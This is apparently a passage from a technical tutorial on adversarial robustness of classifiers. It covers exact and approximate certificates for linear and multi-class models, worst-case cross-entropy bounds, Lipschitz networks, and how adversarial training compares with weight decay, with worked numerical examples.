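4. Check the norm, the units and the space in which the attack takes place. *Sparse Representations Improve Adversarial Robustness of Neural Network Classifiers* applies a linear classifier with weights u to a projected input Wx. Its certificate correctly divides by ‖Wᵀu‖₂, because the adversary changes x. Dividing by ‖u‖₂ would certify a radius in the projected space.
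5. Do not accept a failed attack as a certificate. *Principles of Lipschitz continuity in neural networks* (2026) makes this distinction between adversarial training, which comes with no formal guarantee, and methods that bound how fast the outputs can change. An attack that succeeds gives an upper limit on the true radius; one that fails gives no limit at all.
6. See whether the guarantee is probabilistic. Randomized smoothing usually estimates its vote from random samples, so its radius is sound only with a stated probability, such as 99.9%.
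7. Ask how the code handles rounding. Jin and colleagues searched for perturbations just inside the computed radius that still flip the prediction. When they also measured the perturbation's length in ordinary floating-point arithmetic, they succeeded more than half the time against random linear classifiers, and up to 23% of the time against a linear support vector machine on handwritten digits. Subtracting a small constant from the radius is not a reliable remedy, because the error depends on the model and the data. They recommend interval arithmetic, which tracks a guaranteed range for every number.
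8. Run the method on a two-class linear classifier. At the worked point, any l2 radius above 0.4 is wrong, and δ* scaled to that radius is a counterexample.

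## Several classes and non-linear scores

A linear classifier with K classes has a weight vector w_k and an intercept b_k for each class. It computes the scores s_k = w_k·x + b_k and predicts the class with the largest score. Its certificate is still exact and easy to compute, but the worst-case loss usually has no exact formula.

### The exact certificate

Let y be the true class. A wrong class k catches up with it when the difference s_y − s_k falls to zero. This difference is the score of a two-class linear classifier with weight vector w_y − w_k, so the shortest perturbation that closes it has length (s_y − s_k)/‖w_y − w_k‖₂. For a correct prediction, the largest certifiable radius is the smallest of these lengths:

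min over k ≠ y of (s_y − s_k)/‖w_y − w_k‖₂.

Within this radius every difference stays positive. A perpendicular step of exactly this length towards the nearest boundary produces a tie, so no larger radius is valid. A class with w_k = w_y can be left out, because no perturbation changes its difference.

The worked example extends to three classes with weights (3, 4), (0, 0) and (−9, 9), no intercepts and true class 1. The input is still (0.4, 0.2). Classes 1 and 2 alone reproduce the two-class example.

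| Wrong class | Its score | Difference s₁ − s_k | w₁ − w_k | Norm | Distance |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 0 | 2 | (3, 4) | 5 | 0.4 |
| 3 | −1.8 | 3.8 | (12, −5) | 13 | 0.292 |

Class 2 has the second-highest score, but the boundary with class 3 is closer. A program that compares only the top two scores would wrongly certify a radius of 0.4. A step of length 0.3 along −(12, −5) leads to (0.123, 0.315), where class 3 has a score of 1.73 and class 1 has 1.63.

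For other norms, the dual norm replaces the Euclidean one. For the max norm, Yin and colleagues add ε‖w_k − w_y‖₁ to the score of each wrong class. In the example, the two max-norm distances are 2/7 = 0.286 and 3.8/17 = 0.224.

### Why the worst-case cross-entropy has no simple formula

The usual multi-class loss is the cross-entropy of the softmax probabilities, p_k = e^(s_k)/Σ e^(s_j). It equals

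−ln p_y = ln(1 + Σ exp(s_k − s_y)),

where the sum is over the wrong classes. With two classes it is the logistic loss.

Each term in the sum has its own worst perturbation, −ε(w_y − w_k)/‖w_y − w_k‖₂, but the adversary can choose only one. With two classes there is no conflict, because the sum has only one term. The multi-class hinge loss also avoids the conflict, because it depends only on the largest of the differences s_k − s_y, and one can swap the maximum over perturbations with the maximum over classes, though not with a sum.

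The cross-entropy is convex in δ, so its maximum lies on the surface of the ball, where it can have several local maxima. Bertsimas, Boix and colleagues note in *Robust Upper Bounds for Adversarial Training* (2021) that an exact reformulation generally cannot be obtained when a function is convex in the perturbation, and that researchers use safe approximations instead.

With few classes, a direct search is still possible because only the part of δ in the span of the K − 1 difference vectors affects the loss. With three classes, the search is over a circle at most, however many features there are. In the example at ε = 0.2, the worst perturbation is about (−0.199, 0.024), which is parallel to neither difference vector. It raises the loss from 0.1464 to 0.4030, compared with 0.3882 when aiming only at class 3 and 0.3438 when aiming only at class 2.

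Under an l1 budget, however, checking the 2d corners of the ball gives the exact worst-case cross-entropy, because a convex function on the ball reaches its maximum at a corner. In the example, the worst of the four corners is (−0.2, 0), with a loss of 0.4009.

### A bound that treats each class separately

The cross-entropy depends only on the differences s_k − s_y and increases with each of them. Replacing every difference with the largest value it can reach therefore gives an upper bound:

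worst-case loss ≤ ln(1 + Σ exp(s_k − s_y + ε‖w_k − w_y‖₂)).

Bertsimas and colleagues prove this step for any loss with these two properties. The bound allows a different perturbation against each class, so it is usually too high. In the example, it is ln(1 + e^(−1) + e^(−1.2)) = 0.5123, while the true value is 0.4030.

The bound is exact when a single perturbation is the worst for every wrong class, which happens when all the nonzero vectors w_y − w_k point in the same direction, as is always the case with two classes. It is nearly exact when one wrong class contributes almost all of the sum. The bound is never more than ln(K − 1) too high, because a perturbation aimed only at the wrong class with the largest term already produces that whole term. This limit is 0.693 for three classes and 6.9 for 1,000.

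This bound can also give a certificate, since a cross-entropy below ln 2 guarantees a correct prediction. In the example it certifies a radius of 0.245, while the true radius is 0.292. Part of the shortfall comes from the ln 2 threshold, because with more than two classes the correct class can have the highest probability even when that probability is below 1/2. Even the exact worst-case cross-entropy therefore certifies only 0.275. Checking that each exponent is negative instead recovers the exact certificate.

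For neural networks, Bertsimas and colleagues replace the scores with their linear approximation at the clean input and use the same formula. The result is no longer guaranteed to be an upper bound on the worst-case loss. They compared it with the loss under gradient attacks for networks trained on 46 data sets. It was above the attacked loss 99% of the time with a max-norm budget of 0.01, but only 79% of the time with a budget of 1. These figures may be optimistic, because an attack can miss the worst perturbation. Bertsimas and colleagues also derive a provable bound for networks under l1 attacks, using the fact that the l1 ball has finitely many corners.

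### The softmax expansion

The residual and the uncertainty both have multi-class versions. Let p be the vector of softmax probabilities and e_y the vector with a 1 in position y and zeros elsewhere. Differentiating the cross-entropy with respect to the scores gives

- gradient: p − e_y
- Hessian: diag(p) − ppᵀ

where diag(p) is the matrix with p on its diagonal. The gradient is a vector of residuals. The Hessian is the covariance matrix of a label drawn with the model's probabilities, written as a vector with a single 1. With two classes, the residual vector has entries −q and q, and every entry of the covariance matrix is v or −v.

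Let W be the matrix whose rows are the weight vectors. A perturbation δ changes the scores by Wδ, so to second order

ℓ(x + δ) ≈ ℓ(x) + (p − e_y)ᵀWδ + ½ δᵀWᵀ(diag(p) − ppᵀ)Wδ.

In the example, p = (0.8638, 0.1169, 0.0193), so the residual p − e_y is (−0.1362, 0.1169, 0.0193). The input gradient Wᵀ(p − e_y) is (−0.583, −0.371), with norm 0.691. At ε = 0.2, the first-order term adds at most 0.1381 to the loss.

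With two classes, the same perturbation maximises the first-order term, the second-order term and the true loss. With K > 2 classes, this is no longer true, because the matrix Wᵀ(diag(p) − ppᵀ)W can have rank up to K − 1. Maximising the whole quadratic over the ball gives 0.3492, which is 0.054 below the true worst-case loss.

### Böhning's bound

To turn the expansion into an upper bound, we need a limit on the covariance matrix that holds for every p. Its largest eigenvalue is never above 1/2. *Lipschitz Continuity in Deep Learning* (2026) starts its proof from the fact that, for a unit vector u,

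uᵀ(diag(p) − ppᵀ)u = the variance of u_k when k is drawn from p.

A variance is at most a quarter of the squared range. Two entries of a unit vector differ by at most √2, so the variance of its entries is at most 2/4 = 1/2.

Nair (2025), in *Softmax is 1/2-Lipschitz*, proves that 1/2 is the best possible constant. The eigenvalue equals 1/2 when there are only two classes and they have equal probability. With more classes it only approaches 1/2, because softmax never gives a class a probability of exactly zero. Nair lists many papers that use 1 instead, which is valid but doubles the second-order term, and one that claims 1/4, which is too small.

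The value 1/4 is correct for the two-class margin, and the two limits agree. If we raise the margin by a and split the change evenly between the two scores, the score vector changes by (a/2, −a/2). This change has squared length a²/2, and half of that is a²/4.

A stronger result limits the whole matrix. Böhning (1992), in *Multinomial Logistic Regression Algorithm*, gives it for a model that fixes one class's score at zero, and refers to a 1988 paper with Lindsay for the proof. The web note *Multinomial Logistic Regression* states the symmetric form:

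diag(p) − ppᵀ ≤ ½(I − 11ᵀ/K),

where 1 is the vector of ones and A ≤ B means that B − A has no negative eigenvalues. Böhning wanted to speed up the fitting of multi-class models. Newton's method needs a new Hessian at every step, which for six classes and ten features is a 50 × 50 matrix. With the fixed bound in its place, the algorithm inverts a single 10 × 10 matrix once, and the likelihood still never decreases.

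The matrix I − 11ᵀ/K subtracts the mean from a vector. It appears because adding the same number to every score changes no probability. Let W_c be W with its mean row subtracted from every row, and let ‖W_c‖ be its largest singular value. Bounding the first-order and second-order terms separately gives

worst-case loss ≤ clean loss + ε‖Wᵀ(p − e_y)‖₂ + ε²‖W_c‖²/4.

With K = 2 and w = w₁ − w₂, the centred rows are w/2 and −w/2, so ‖W_c‖² = ‖w‖₂²/2. The middle term becomes qr, and the last term becomes ε²‖w‖₂²/8 = r²/8, the same as in the two-class curvature bound. Without centring, the rows w and 0 would make the last term r²/4, twice as large. Adding the same large vector to both rows could make the uncentred bound arbitrarily loose without changing the classifier.

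The next table compares the formulas for the three-class example at ε = 0.2.

| Formula | Value | Type |
|---|---|---|
| First order | 0.2846 | lower bound |
| Second-order expansion | 0.3492 | approximation |
| Best attack on a single class | 0.3882 | lower bound |
| Exact, by search | 0.4030 | exact |
| Separate bound for each class | 0.5123 | upper bound |
| Curvature, centred | 1.3467 | upper bound |
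| Curvature, not centred | 1.9105 | upper bound |

The curvature bound is loose here, as it is for confident two-class models. It beats the class-by-class bound only when ε is below about 0.006. At such small budgets the first-order term matters most, and the residual vector accounts for the wrong classes' contributions pointing in different directions.

### You and Lee's bound for neural networks

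The curvature bound is more useful for neural networks. The scores of a network, also called logits, are a complicated function f(x) of the input, but the cross-entropy depends on the logits in the same way as before. You and Lee therefore expand the loss around the clean logits instead of the clean input. Writing Δ = f(x + δ) − f(x) for the change in the logits, Taylor's theorem gives

loss at x + δ = clean loss + Δᵀ(p − e_y) + ½ ΔᵀHΔ,

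where H is the covariance matrix at some point between the two logit vectors. Its largest eigenvalue is at most 1/2, so

loss at x + δ ≤ clean loss + Δᵀ(p − e_y) + ¼‖Δ‖₂².

This holds for any network and any δ, however large. By Böhning's result, subtracting the mean from Δ before squaring it would tighten the bound with almost no extra computation.

You and Lee use the right-hand side as a training loss. An existing attack finds a perturbation for each image, and training minimises the bound at that perturbation instead of the loss. They trained ResNet-18 (an 18-layer image network) on CIFAR-10 (small images in ten classes), limiting each perturbation to a max-norm of 8/255. They measured robust accuracy with AutoAttack, a set of four strong attacks. The table gives accuracies in percent, first for training with the usual adversarial loss and then for training with the bound.

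| Attack used in training | Clean accuracy | AutoAttack accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| PGD (ten steps) | 81.53 → 80.24 | 48.33 → 49.91 |
| N-FGSM (one step) | 81.21 → 80.76 | 45.17 → 47.00 |
| FGSM-CKPT (one step) | 90.02 → 87.63 | 37.22 → 41.53 |
| FGSM-PGI (one step) | 81.48 → 80.45 | 48.41 → 48.35 |
| FGSM-RS (one step) | 84.32 → 71.13 | 43.34 → 38.48 |

In most cases, training with the bound improves robustness but slightly lowers clean accuracy. However, with PGD training, moving gradually from the bound to the usual loss improved both, to 82.78% clean and 49.02% robust accuracy. The benefit shrinks as the perturbation budget grows. In separate runs with PGD training, the gain in robust accuracy fell from 2.1 points at 4/255 to 0.7 points at 16/255. You and Lee attribute this to the growing gap between the bound and the loss.

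FGSM-RS, which takes one gradient step from a random start, is the clear failure. According to You and Lee, this method often finds poor perturbations, so the bound smooths the loss in the wrong places. That explanation is plausible but incomplete. On a larger network, WideResNet-34-10, the bound raised the robust accuracy of FGSM-RS from 45.18% to 46.65%, while the gradual schedule lowered it to 36.78%.

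The smaller gains need some caution. With 10,000 test images, an accuracy near 50% has a sampling error of about half a point, but differences between runs may matter more. The N-FGSM baseline's robust accuracy is 45.17% in the main results and 48.98% in the appendix, at the same budget and with nominally the same setup. That difference is twice the improvement from the bound.

The bound is not a certificate because it covers only the perturbation the attack found. At the two-class worked point, suppose an attack with ε = 0.2 returns δ = (−0.16, 0.12), which is perpendicular to w. The score does not change, so Δ = 0 and the bound equals the clean loss, 0.1269, while the true worst-case loss is 0.3133. A certificate would need the largest value of the bound over the whole ball. For a network, finding that value is as hard as finding the worst-case loss.

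Ordinary adversarial training has the same limitation. Brau, Piras and colleagues (2026) point out in *Lipschitz Thinking* that it minimises a lower bound on the worst-case loss, because the attack only approximates the inner maximum.

### SOAR and Jacobian regularisation

Some training methods avoid the attack by penalising derivatives of the network. These penalties approximate the worst-case loss and do not bound it.

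*SOAR*, the second-order penalty of Ma and colleagues, is an upper bound on the Taylor polynomial of the loss, but that polynomial can be below the loss, so the penalty can be too. In experiments on CIFAR-10 with a max-norm budget of 8/255, a ResNet-10 trained with SOAR had 53.40% accuracy under an attack that maximises the cross-entropy, but only 18.25% under one that targets differences between logits. Ordinary adversarial training gave 41.57% and 38.99%, respectively. Ma and colleagues suggest that SOAR may overfit to cross-entropy attacks or partly hide the gradients that such attacks follow.

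Jacobian regularisation penalises the derivatives of the scores with respect to the input, which form the Jacobian matrix J. Wu and Li (2024), in *Adversarially robust generalization theory via Jacobian regularization for deep neural networks*, start from the first-order expansion. If the loss changes by at most L per unit change in the scores, the first-order term is at most

εL‖J‖_F ≤ ε/2 + εL²‖J‖_F²/2,

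where ‖J‖_F is the square root of the sum of the squared entries. Their training loss drops the constant ε/2 and multiplies the rest by an adjustable factor λ. They call the result an approximate upper bound.

Even for a linear classifier with λ = 1, the penalty can be lower than the true increase in loss. If we reduce the weights in the two-class worked example to (0.3, 0.4) and split the score evenly between two logits, then ‖J‖_F² = 0.125. With L² = 2 and ε = 0.2, the penalty is 0.025, while the true increase in loss is 0.046.

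An advantage over SOAR is that the penalty does not vanish when the model is confident. Wu and Li note that when the loss is small, its gradient is also small, but the Jacobian of the scores can still be large.

### Feature maps with a known Lipschitz constant

A non-linear classifier can have a real certificate if we know how much its features can move. Suppose that a network computes features φ(x) and a linear layer turns them into scores, s_k = w_k·φ(x) + b_k. Suppose also that φ has Lipschitz constant L, meaning that ‖φ(x′) − φ(x)‖₂ ≤ L‖x′ − x‖₂ for all inputs. An adversary with budget ε can then move the features by at most Lε. Applying the linear certificate in feature space gives the radius

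min over k ≠ y of (s_y − s_k)/(L‖w_y − w_k‖₂).

Replacing ε with Lε also makes the class-by-class bound on the cross-entropy valid for this network. The certificate is sound but usually not complete, because the network may be unable to produce the worst-case feature vector.

*Lipschitz-Based Robustness Certification Under Floating-Point Execution* (2026) describes certificates of this form, with a separate constant for each pair of classes. It stresses that a sound certificate needs an upper bound on the network's sensitivity, since a constant that is too small makes the radius too large.

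Brau and colleagues give a simpler certificate that uses one constant for the whole score vector. If L is now the Lipschitz constant of the map from inputs to scores, the radius is

(top score − second-highest score)/(√2 L).

The factor √2 appears because a change of length 1 in the score vector can change the difference between two scores by up to √2. Unlike the false shortcut above, this formula is valid with only the top two scores, because L covers every class.

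Using one constant for all classes can give a radius well below the exact one. For the three-class linear example, L is the largest singular value of W, 12.75, so the radius is 2/(1.414 × 12.75) = 0.111, while the exact value is 0.292. Centring the rows of W lowers L to 10.31 and raises the radius to 0.137. The rest of the gap comes from combining the smallest score difference, which belongs to class 2, with a constant that is large because of class 3.

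For deep networks, the main difficulty is finding a tight L. Multiplying the layers' constants gives a valid L, but it can be far too large. For example, if one layer stretches only the first coordinate by 10 and the next stretches only the second by 10, the product is 100, although the two layers together stretch no vector by more than 10. *From Approximation to Emergence* warns that global constants are often much too loose, and that sharper local ones require more careful analysis.

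Researchers avoid much of this looseness by designing layers that make the product tight. An orthogonal matrix preserves lengths, so a chain of such matrices has a Lipschitz constant of exactly 1. Common activation functions such as ReLU have a constant of at most 1. The certificate then requires only one pass through the network, but training has to produce large score differences under this constraint.

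Such networks have mostly had 32 million parameters or fewer because training them takes so much computation. In *LipNeXt*, Hu, Hu and Fredrikson (2026) scaled them to between one and two billion. They update each matrix directly within the set of orthogonal matrices, using a fast approximation to the matrix exponential. The approximation introduces small errors, so they replace every matrix with the nearest orthogonal one at the end of each epoch.

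LipNeXt also avoids ordinary convolutions and attention, which has no simple Lipschitz bound. Hu and colleagues prove that a single-channel convolution with wrap-around edges preserves lengths only if it shifts the image, possibly with a change of sign, so they use shifts instead of convolutions. On ImageNet, their models improved certified accuracy over earlier Lipschitz networks by up to 8% at an l2 radius of 1.

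## Training with the worst-case loss

The worst-case loss can also serve as a training objective. Given n training examples with margins mᵢ, adversarial training of a linear classifier minimises the average

J(w, b) = (1/n) Σ ln(1 + exp(−mᵢ + ε‖w‖₂)).

Unlike adversarial training of a neural network, this requires no search for bad perturbations.

### Convexity and the gradient

J is convex in w and b, so gradient methods cannot get stuck in a poor local minimum. Each exponent is a linear function of the weights plus a norm, which makes it convex. The function ln(1 + e^u) is convex and increasing, so applying it to each exponent preserves convexity, as does averaging the results.

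For w ≠ 0 the gradient is

- with respect to w: (1/n) Σ q̃ᵢ(−yᵢxᵢ + εw/‖w‖₂)
- with respect to b: −(1/n) Σ q̃ᵢyᵢ

where q̃ᵢ = σ(r − mᵢ) is the residual after the attack. Each term is the ordinary logistic gradient at the attacked input xᵢ + δᵢ*. One can therefore attack every example, take an ordinary gradient step on the moved inputs, and repeat with fresh attacks. Li, Fang and colleagues (2020), in *Implicit Bias of Gradient Descent Based Adversarial Training on Separable Data*, point out that this procedure is the same as gradient descent on the closed formula. At the worked point with ε = 0.2, the attacked residual is 0.2689 and the moved input is (0.28, 0.04), so the gradient is −0.2689 × (0.28, 0.04) = (−0.0753, −0.0108).

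### When the best weights are zero

The norm has a corner at w = 0, and a large enough budget puts the minimum there. Take a classifier without an intercept, and let μ be the mean of yᵢxᵢ. The average margin is w·μ, which is at most ‖w‖₂‖μ‖₂. Jensen's inequality for convex functions then gives

J(w) ≥ ln(1 + exp(−w·μ + ε‖w‖₂)) ≥ ln(1 + exp((ε − ‖μ‖₂)‖w‖₂)).

If ε ≥ ‖μ‖₂, the right-hand side is at least ln 2, which is the loss at w = 0, so no other weights do better. If ε < ‖μ‖₂, a small step from zero along μ lowers the loss, at an initial rate of (‖μ‖₂ − ε)/2. So w = 0 minimizes the worst-case loss exactly when ε ≥ ‖μ‖₂.

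With an intercept, the threshold on ε is half the distance between the class means μ₊ and μ₋. At w = 0, the best intercept makes the model predict probability p for every input, where p is the fraction of positive examples. Moving w away from zero along a unit vector u then changes the loss at an initial rate of p(1 − p)(2ε − u·(μ₊ − μ₋)). This rate is non-negative in every direction exactly when ε ≥ ‖μ₊ − μ₋‖₂/2.

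When the data are separable, meaning that some linear classifier gets every training example right, there is another threshold for ε. It is γ, the largest distance that such a classifier can keep between its boundary and all the training points. If ε < γ, scaling up the weights of the classifier that achieves γ drives J towards zero, which no finite weights attain. If ε > γ, every w has some example with mᵢ ≤ γ‖w‖₂, so J is at least ln(1 + exp((ε − γ)‖w‖₂))/n. This bound grows with ‖w‖₂, so the best weights are finite. Li and colleagues prove the corresponding result for the exponential loss, e^(−m).

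Their experiments use four points without an intercept, for which yᵢxᵢ is (−0.5, 1), (0.5, 1), (0.75, 1) and (2, 1). Here γ = 1 and ‖μ‖₂ = 1.21. Minimising J at several budgets gives:

| Budget ε | Norm of the best weights | Average worst-case loss | Points that resist the attack |
|---|---|---|---|
| below 1 | grows without limit | approaches 0 | 4 |
| 1.05 | 2.98 | 0.616 | 3 |
| 1.1 | 1.37 | 0.661 | 3 |
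| 1.2 | 0.11 | 0.693 | 2 |
| 1.22 | 0 | 0.693 | 0 |

The change is abrupt. A budget 22% above γ is enough to wipe out the classifier.

### A penalty inside the loss and a penalty outside it

Ordinary regularised logistic regression minimises the average clean loss plus λ‖w‖₂. J contains the same norm, but inside the logarithm. When λ = ε, the regularised objective equals the average of the slope bound, so it is never below J. The table shows how much the norm term adds to the loss of one example under each objective when r = 1.

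| Margin | Added by the inside penalty | Added by the outside penalty | Attacked residual q̃ |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | 0.011 | 1 | 0.018 |
| 2 | 0.186 | 1 | 0.269 |
| −1 | 0.814 | 1 | 0.881 |

In the gradient, the inside penalty shrinks the weights with strength ε times the average attacked residual, while the outside penalty shrinks them with constant strength λ. At w = 0 every residual is 1/2, so without an intercept the outside penalty makes zero weights optimal at λ = ‖μ‖₂/2, half the threshold for J. This value is 0.61 for the four points. Adversarial training with ε = 0.95 can therefore still make all four points robust, but an outside penalty with λ = 0.95 sets all the weights to zero.

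Goodfellow and colleagues described this difference for the max norm, where the penalty is ε‖w‖₁. They argued that the inside penalty can disappear once the model makes confident enough predictions, and that weight decay (the outside penalty) is more pessimistic because it remains even then. They also acknowledged that adversarial training worsens underfitting in a model that already underfits. Their evidence came from a neural network trained on handwritten digits, where adversarial training worked well with ε = 0.25, while an l1 penalty with a coefficient of only 0.0025 on the first layer kept the training error above 5%.

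Galloway, Tanay and Taylor (2018), in *Adversarial Training Versus Weight Decay*, reply that this is a single trial, and that Goodfellow and colleagues report no test of weight decay on the logistic regression they analysed. They also correct the original formula, which leaves the label out of the perturbation, so the "attack" helps the model on negative examples.

Galloway and colleagues mainly object that the penalty fades only if predictions are confident and correct, which requires a small ε. In the attacked margin ‖w‖₂(D − ε), adversarial training shifts every distance D by ε, while weight decay changes only the scale ‖w‖₂. They prefer weight decay because changing the scale never pushes a correctly classified point across the boundary.

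Comparing ε with the threshold γ resolves much of this dispute. On separable data with ε < γ, the penalty inside the loss fades as training proceeds, as Goodfellow and colleagues expected. When ε > γ, at least one example is always on the wrong side of the decision boundary after the attack, and its penalty cannot fade.

Minimising J does not teach the model to prefer wrong predictions, even when ε is large, although Galloway and colleagues warn that it may. By Jensen's inequality, any non-zero weights with an average margin of zero or less have J above ln 2, which is the value of J when all parameters are zero. The minimiser therefore has either a positive average margin or zero weights, in which case it is useless as a classifier.

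The experiments repeat Goodfellow and colleagues' test on images of 3s and 7s. Without a defence, logistic regression had error rates of 1.6% on clean images and 99% under attack. With l2 weight decay, the rates were about 4% and 59%. Adversarial training at ε = 0.25 had about the same clean error and 29% error under attack. It reached the same solution from every starting point tested, as expected for a convex problem. A much stronger l1 penalty lowered the error under attack further, to 25%.

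Adversarial training clearly beat moderate weight decay on the attack used in training. Galloway and colleagues still favour weight decay because of a different attack, which sets a few well-chosen pixels to 1. That attack quickly reduced the adversarially trained model's accuracy to chance, while the model with l2 weight decay was reasonably robust to both attacks. This is a good reason not to rely on one norm, but it doesn't show that the inside penalty is the wrong way to defend against the chosen norm.

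With the exponential loss, a norm penalty inside the loss and one added outside it can produce the same weights. An attack multiplies every example's loss by the same factor e^r, where r = ε‖w‖₂, since e^(r − m) = e^r e^(−m). The logarithm of the average worst-case loss is therefore the logarithm of the average clean loss plus ε‖w‖₂. Li and colleagues conclude that for ε > γ the minimiser also solves an ordinary penalised problem with a suitable λ. Their proof gives a λ that is too large by a factor of e^r, and the correct value is ε times the clean loss at the minimiser. With the logistic loss, the factor varies between examples, so the penalty inside the loss also changes how much each example counts.

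### Adversaries that match the outside penalty

The outside penalty is too pessimistic for an adversary with a separate budget for each example, but it is exact for some stronger adversaries. Xu, Caramanis and Mannor (2008), in *Robustness and Regularization of Support Vector Machines*, consider an adversary who has one budget for the whole training set and may divide it as they like: Σ‖δᵢ‖₂ ≤ c. For the hinge loss and non-separable data, they prove that

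largest total hinge loss = total clean hinge loss + c‖w‖₂.

The hinge loss never rises by more than the margin falls, so the adversary can add at most c‖w‖₂ to the total loss. The adversary reaches this maximum by using the whole budget on one misclassified example, where the loss rises by exactly as much as the margin falls. Such an example exists for every w because the data are not separable.

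The four margins used earlier for robust error rates are 4, 3, 2 and 0.5, with ‖w‖₂ = 5. Individual budgets of 0.2 raise the average hinge loss from 0.125 to 0.375. A shared budget of 0.8 lets the adversary lower the last margin by 4, to −3.5. This raises that example's loss to 4.5 and the average to 0.125 + 0.2 × 5 = 1.125. These points are separable, but the formula still holds at these weights because one margin is below 1.

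The match is only approximate for the logistic loss because its slope is always below 1. Even the best use of the shared budget gives an average of 0.931, compared with 1.167 for the outside penalty. The gap closes if the adversary may also split examples, moving a small fraction of an example's weight a long way and leaving the rest in place.

The Wasserstein distance (of type 1) describes this power. It is the smallest average distance that one must move probability mass to turn one distribution into another. Suppose the adversary may choose any distribution within distance λ of the training data but may not change labels. They can move a fraction p of the mass by λ/p, directly against the classifier. At a point with margin m, this raises the average loss by at least

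λ‖w‖₂ − p ln(1 + e^m),

which approaches λ‖w‖₂ as p shrinks. The slope bound rules out anything larger, so the worst-case average is exactly the clean average plus λ‖w‖₂.

*Distributionally Robust Logistic Regression* (2015) used this kind of optimisation to derive and interpret penalties for logistic regression. *Robust Wasserstein Profile Inference and Applications to Machine Learning* (2016) showed that it exactly matches norm-penalised training for the logistic and hinge losses. *Wasserstein Distributionally Robust Optimization* (2019) gives the general rule that the penalty is the dual of the norm that measures movement, multiplied by the Wasserstein radius.

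The match depends on the labels being fixed. *Worst-case sensitivity* (2020) treats a more general problem in which the adversary can also flip a label by using κ of its budget. This problem reduces to the plain penalty when κ is infinite. Flipping a label raises the logistic loss by exactly m, while using κ to move the input raises it by at most κ‖w‖₂. Flipping therefore raises the loss more than moving the input only for points farther than κ from the boundary.

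This adversary is hardly realistic. With λ = 0.2 and p = 0.01, the adversary moves 1% of the data by 20 units, although the features of the worked point are below 1. The equivalence explains what the outside penalty guards against, but it is little reason to expect such an attack.

### Using both penalties

Selvi, Kreačić and colleagues (2024), in *Distributionally and Adversarially Robust Logistic Regression via Intersecting Wasserstein Balls*, combine the two adversaries. One perturbs each input at test time. The other shifts the whole distribution, to represent the difference between a finite training sample and the population. With fixed labels and l2 distances, their objective becomes

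(1/n) Σ ln(1 + exp(−mᵢ + ε‖w‖₂)) + λ‖w‖₂.

The Wasserstein argument applies unchanged to the attacked loss because, like the clean loss, it is convex in the score and has a slope of at most 1. The problem stays convex, and a standard solver handles it in polynomial time. The outer term also guarantees finite weights on separable data.

Selvi and colleagues note that the per-example attack is a type-infinity Wasserstein adversary, which limits the largest distance that any mass moves, while type 1 limits the average distance. Increasing ε is therefore no substitute for the outer term. They add that protecting against sampling error with type infinity usually requires impractically large radii.

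The experiments used ten public data sets, training on 15% of each and attacking the test points with an l2 budget of 0.05. The combination had lower error than adversarial training alone, which had lower error than ordinary logistic regression. A version that also used synthetic data had the lowest error. The experiments allowed label flips and measured movement in the l1 norm, so the outer penalty was the largest absolute weight, not ‖w‖₂. Small training sets favour any method that adds regularisation, and the trainer knew the attack strength in advance.

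### The maximum-margin direction

On separable data with ε < γ, the weights grow forever, and what matters is the direction in which they grow. The maximum-margin direction is the unit vector u that keeps the nearest training point as far as possible from the boundary. An l2 attack does not change it. For any unit vector u and intercept b, the smallest margin after the attack is

minᵢ yᵢ(u·xᵢ + b) − ε.

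The attack reduces every candidate's distance by ε, so the best candidate before the attack is still the best afterwards, with distance γ − ε instead of γ.

If the weights have norm R and the smallest attacked margin per unit of norm is g, then the training loss J is between ln(1 + e^(−Rg))/n and ln(1 + e^(−Rg)). For large R, the direction with the largest g therefore has the lowest loss.

A max-norm attack subtracts ε‖u‖₁ instead, which depends on u, so it can change the best direction. *Adversarial Training with Large Step Sizes* gives an example with two positive points, (0.5, 0.25) and (0.5, 0.5), and no intercept. The clean maximum-margin direction is (0.894, 0.447). The worst-case max-norm attack with a budget of 0.25 moves the points to (0.25, 0) and (0.25, 0.25), and the best direction becomes (1, 0). This raises the max-norm distance from the nearest point to the boundary from 0.417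 to 0.5. With an l2 budget of 0.25, the best direction stays at (0.894, 0.447).

On separable data, l2 adversarial training and ordinary gradient descent both eventually converge to the maximum-margin direction, but adversarial training can converge faster.

### How fast gradient descent gets there

The main results cover different attacks and losses, but all assume separable data and a budget small enough that some classifier labels every training point correctly under any attack within it. In the table, t is the number of steps and θ is the angle between the weights and their limiting direction.

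| Source | Attack | Loss | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| *Convergence and Margin of Adversarial Training on Separable Data* | l2 | logistic | worst-case loss falls like (ln t)²/t |
| Li and colleagues | l2 | exponential | 1 − cos θ falls like 1/√t, up to logarithms, with ε tuned to t |
| Li and colleagues | max norm and others | exponential | 1 − cos θ falls like 1/ln t |
| *Adversarial Training with Large Step Sizes* | max norm | logistic | distance between unit directions falls like (ln ln t)/ln t |

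For l2 attacks, *Convergence and Margin of Adversarial Training on Separable Data* proves that gradient descent on the worst-case loss finds a boundary at least ε from every training point after a number of steps polynomial in 1/(γ − ε). Gradient descent on the ordinary loss can take exponentially many steps to do the same.

Training with the worst-case loss can move the boundary away from the data in far fewer steps than training with the clean loss. In one example, the only training point is (1, 0) with label +1, and gradient descent starts from the weights (0, 5) with step size 1 and no intercept. The clean gradient always points along the first axis, so the second weight stays at 5 while the first grows like ln t, and the boundary takes about 30,000 steps to reach a distance of 0.9 from the point. With ε = 0.9, the attack adds the term εw/‖w‖₂ to the gradient, which shrinks the second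 weight, and training reaches the same distance in seven steps. The starting weights were deliberately chosen to be bad, and from zero weights both methods find the right direction in one step.

This result depends on the gradient steps. The same paper considers a trainer who keeps all past adversarial examples and, in each round, picks any classifier that separates them. In the worst case, the number of rounds this trainer needs to reach a good distance grows exponentially with the number of features, because so many poor separators are available.

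Li and colleagues show that, with l2 perturbations, the direction of the weights can converge faster than the 1/ln t rate of ordinary training, but this requires tuning ε in a way that is hard in practice. They show that the part of the weights perpendicular to the maximum-margin direction stays bounded, while the norm grows at least like (ln t)/(γ − ε). At a fixed ε, this argument gives an error proportional to (γ − ε)/ln t, which is still logarithmic. To get the fast rate, γ − ε must shrink like √(ln T/T), where T is the planned number of steps. Ignoring constants, a million steps require ε to be within about 0.004 of γ. The trainer usually doesn't know γ, and setting ε above it changes the problem to one with finite weights.

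They also prove that adversarial training lowers the clean loss much faster than ordinary training. Part of that speedup comes from the weights growing faster, which lowers the clean loss on separable data without moving the decision boundary.

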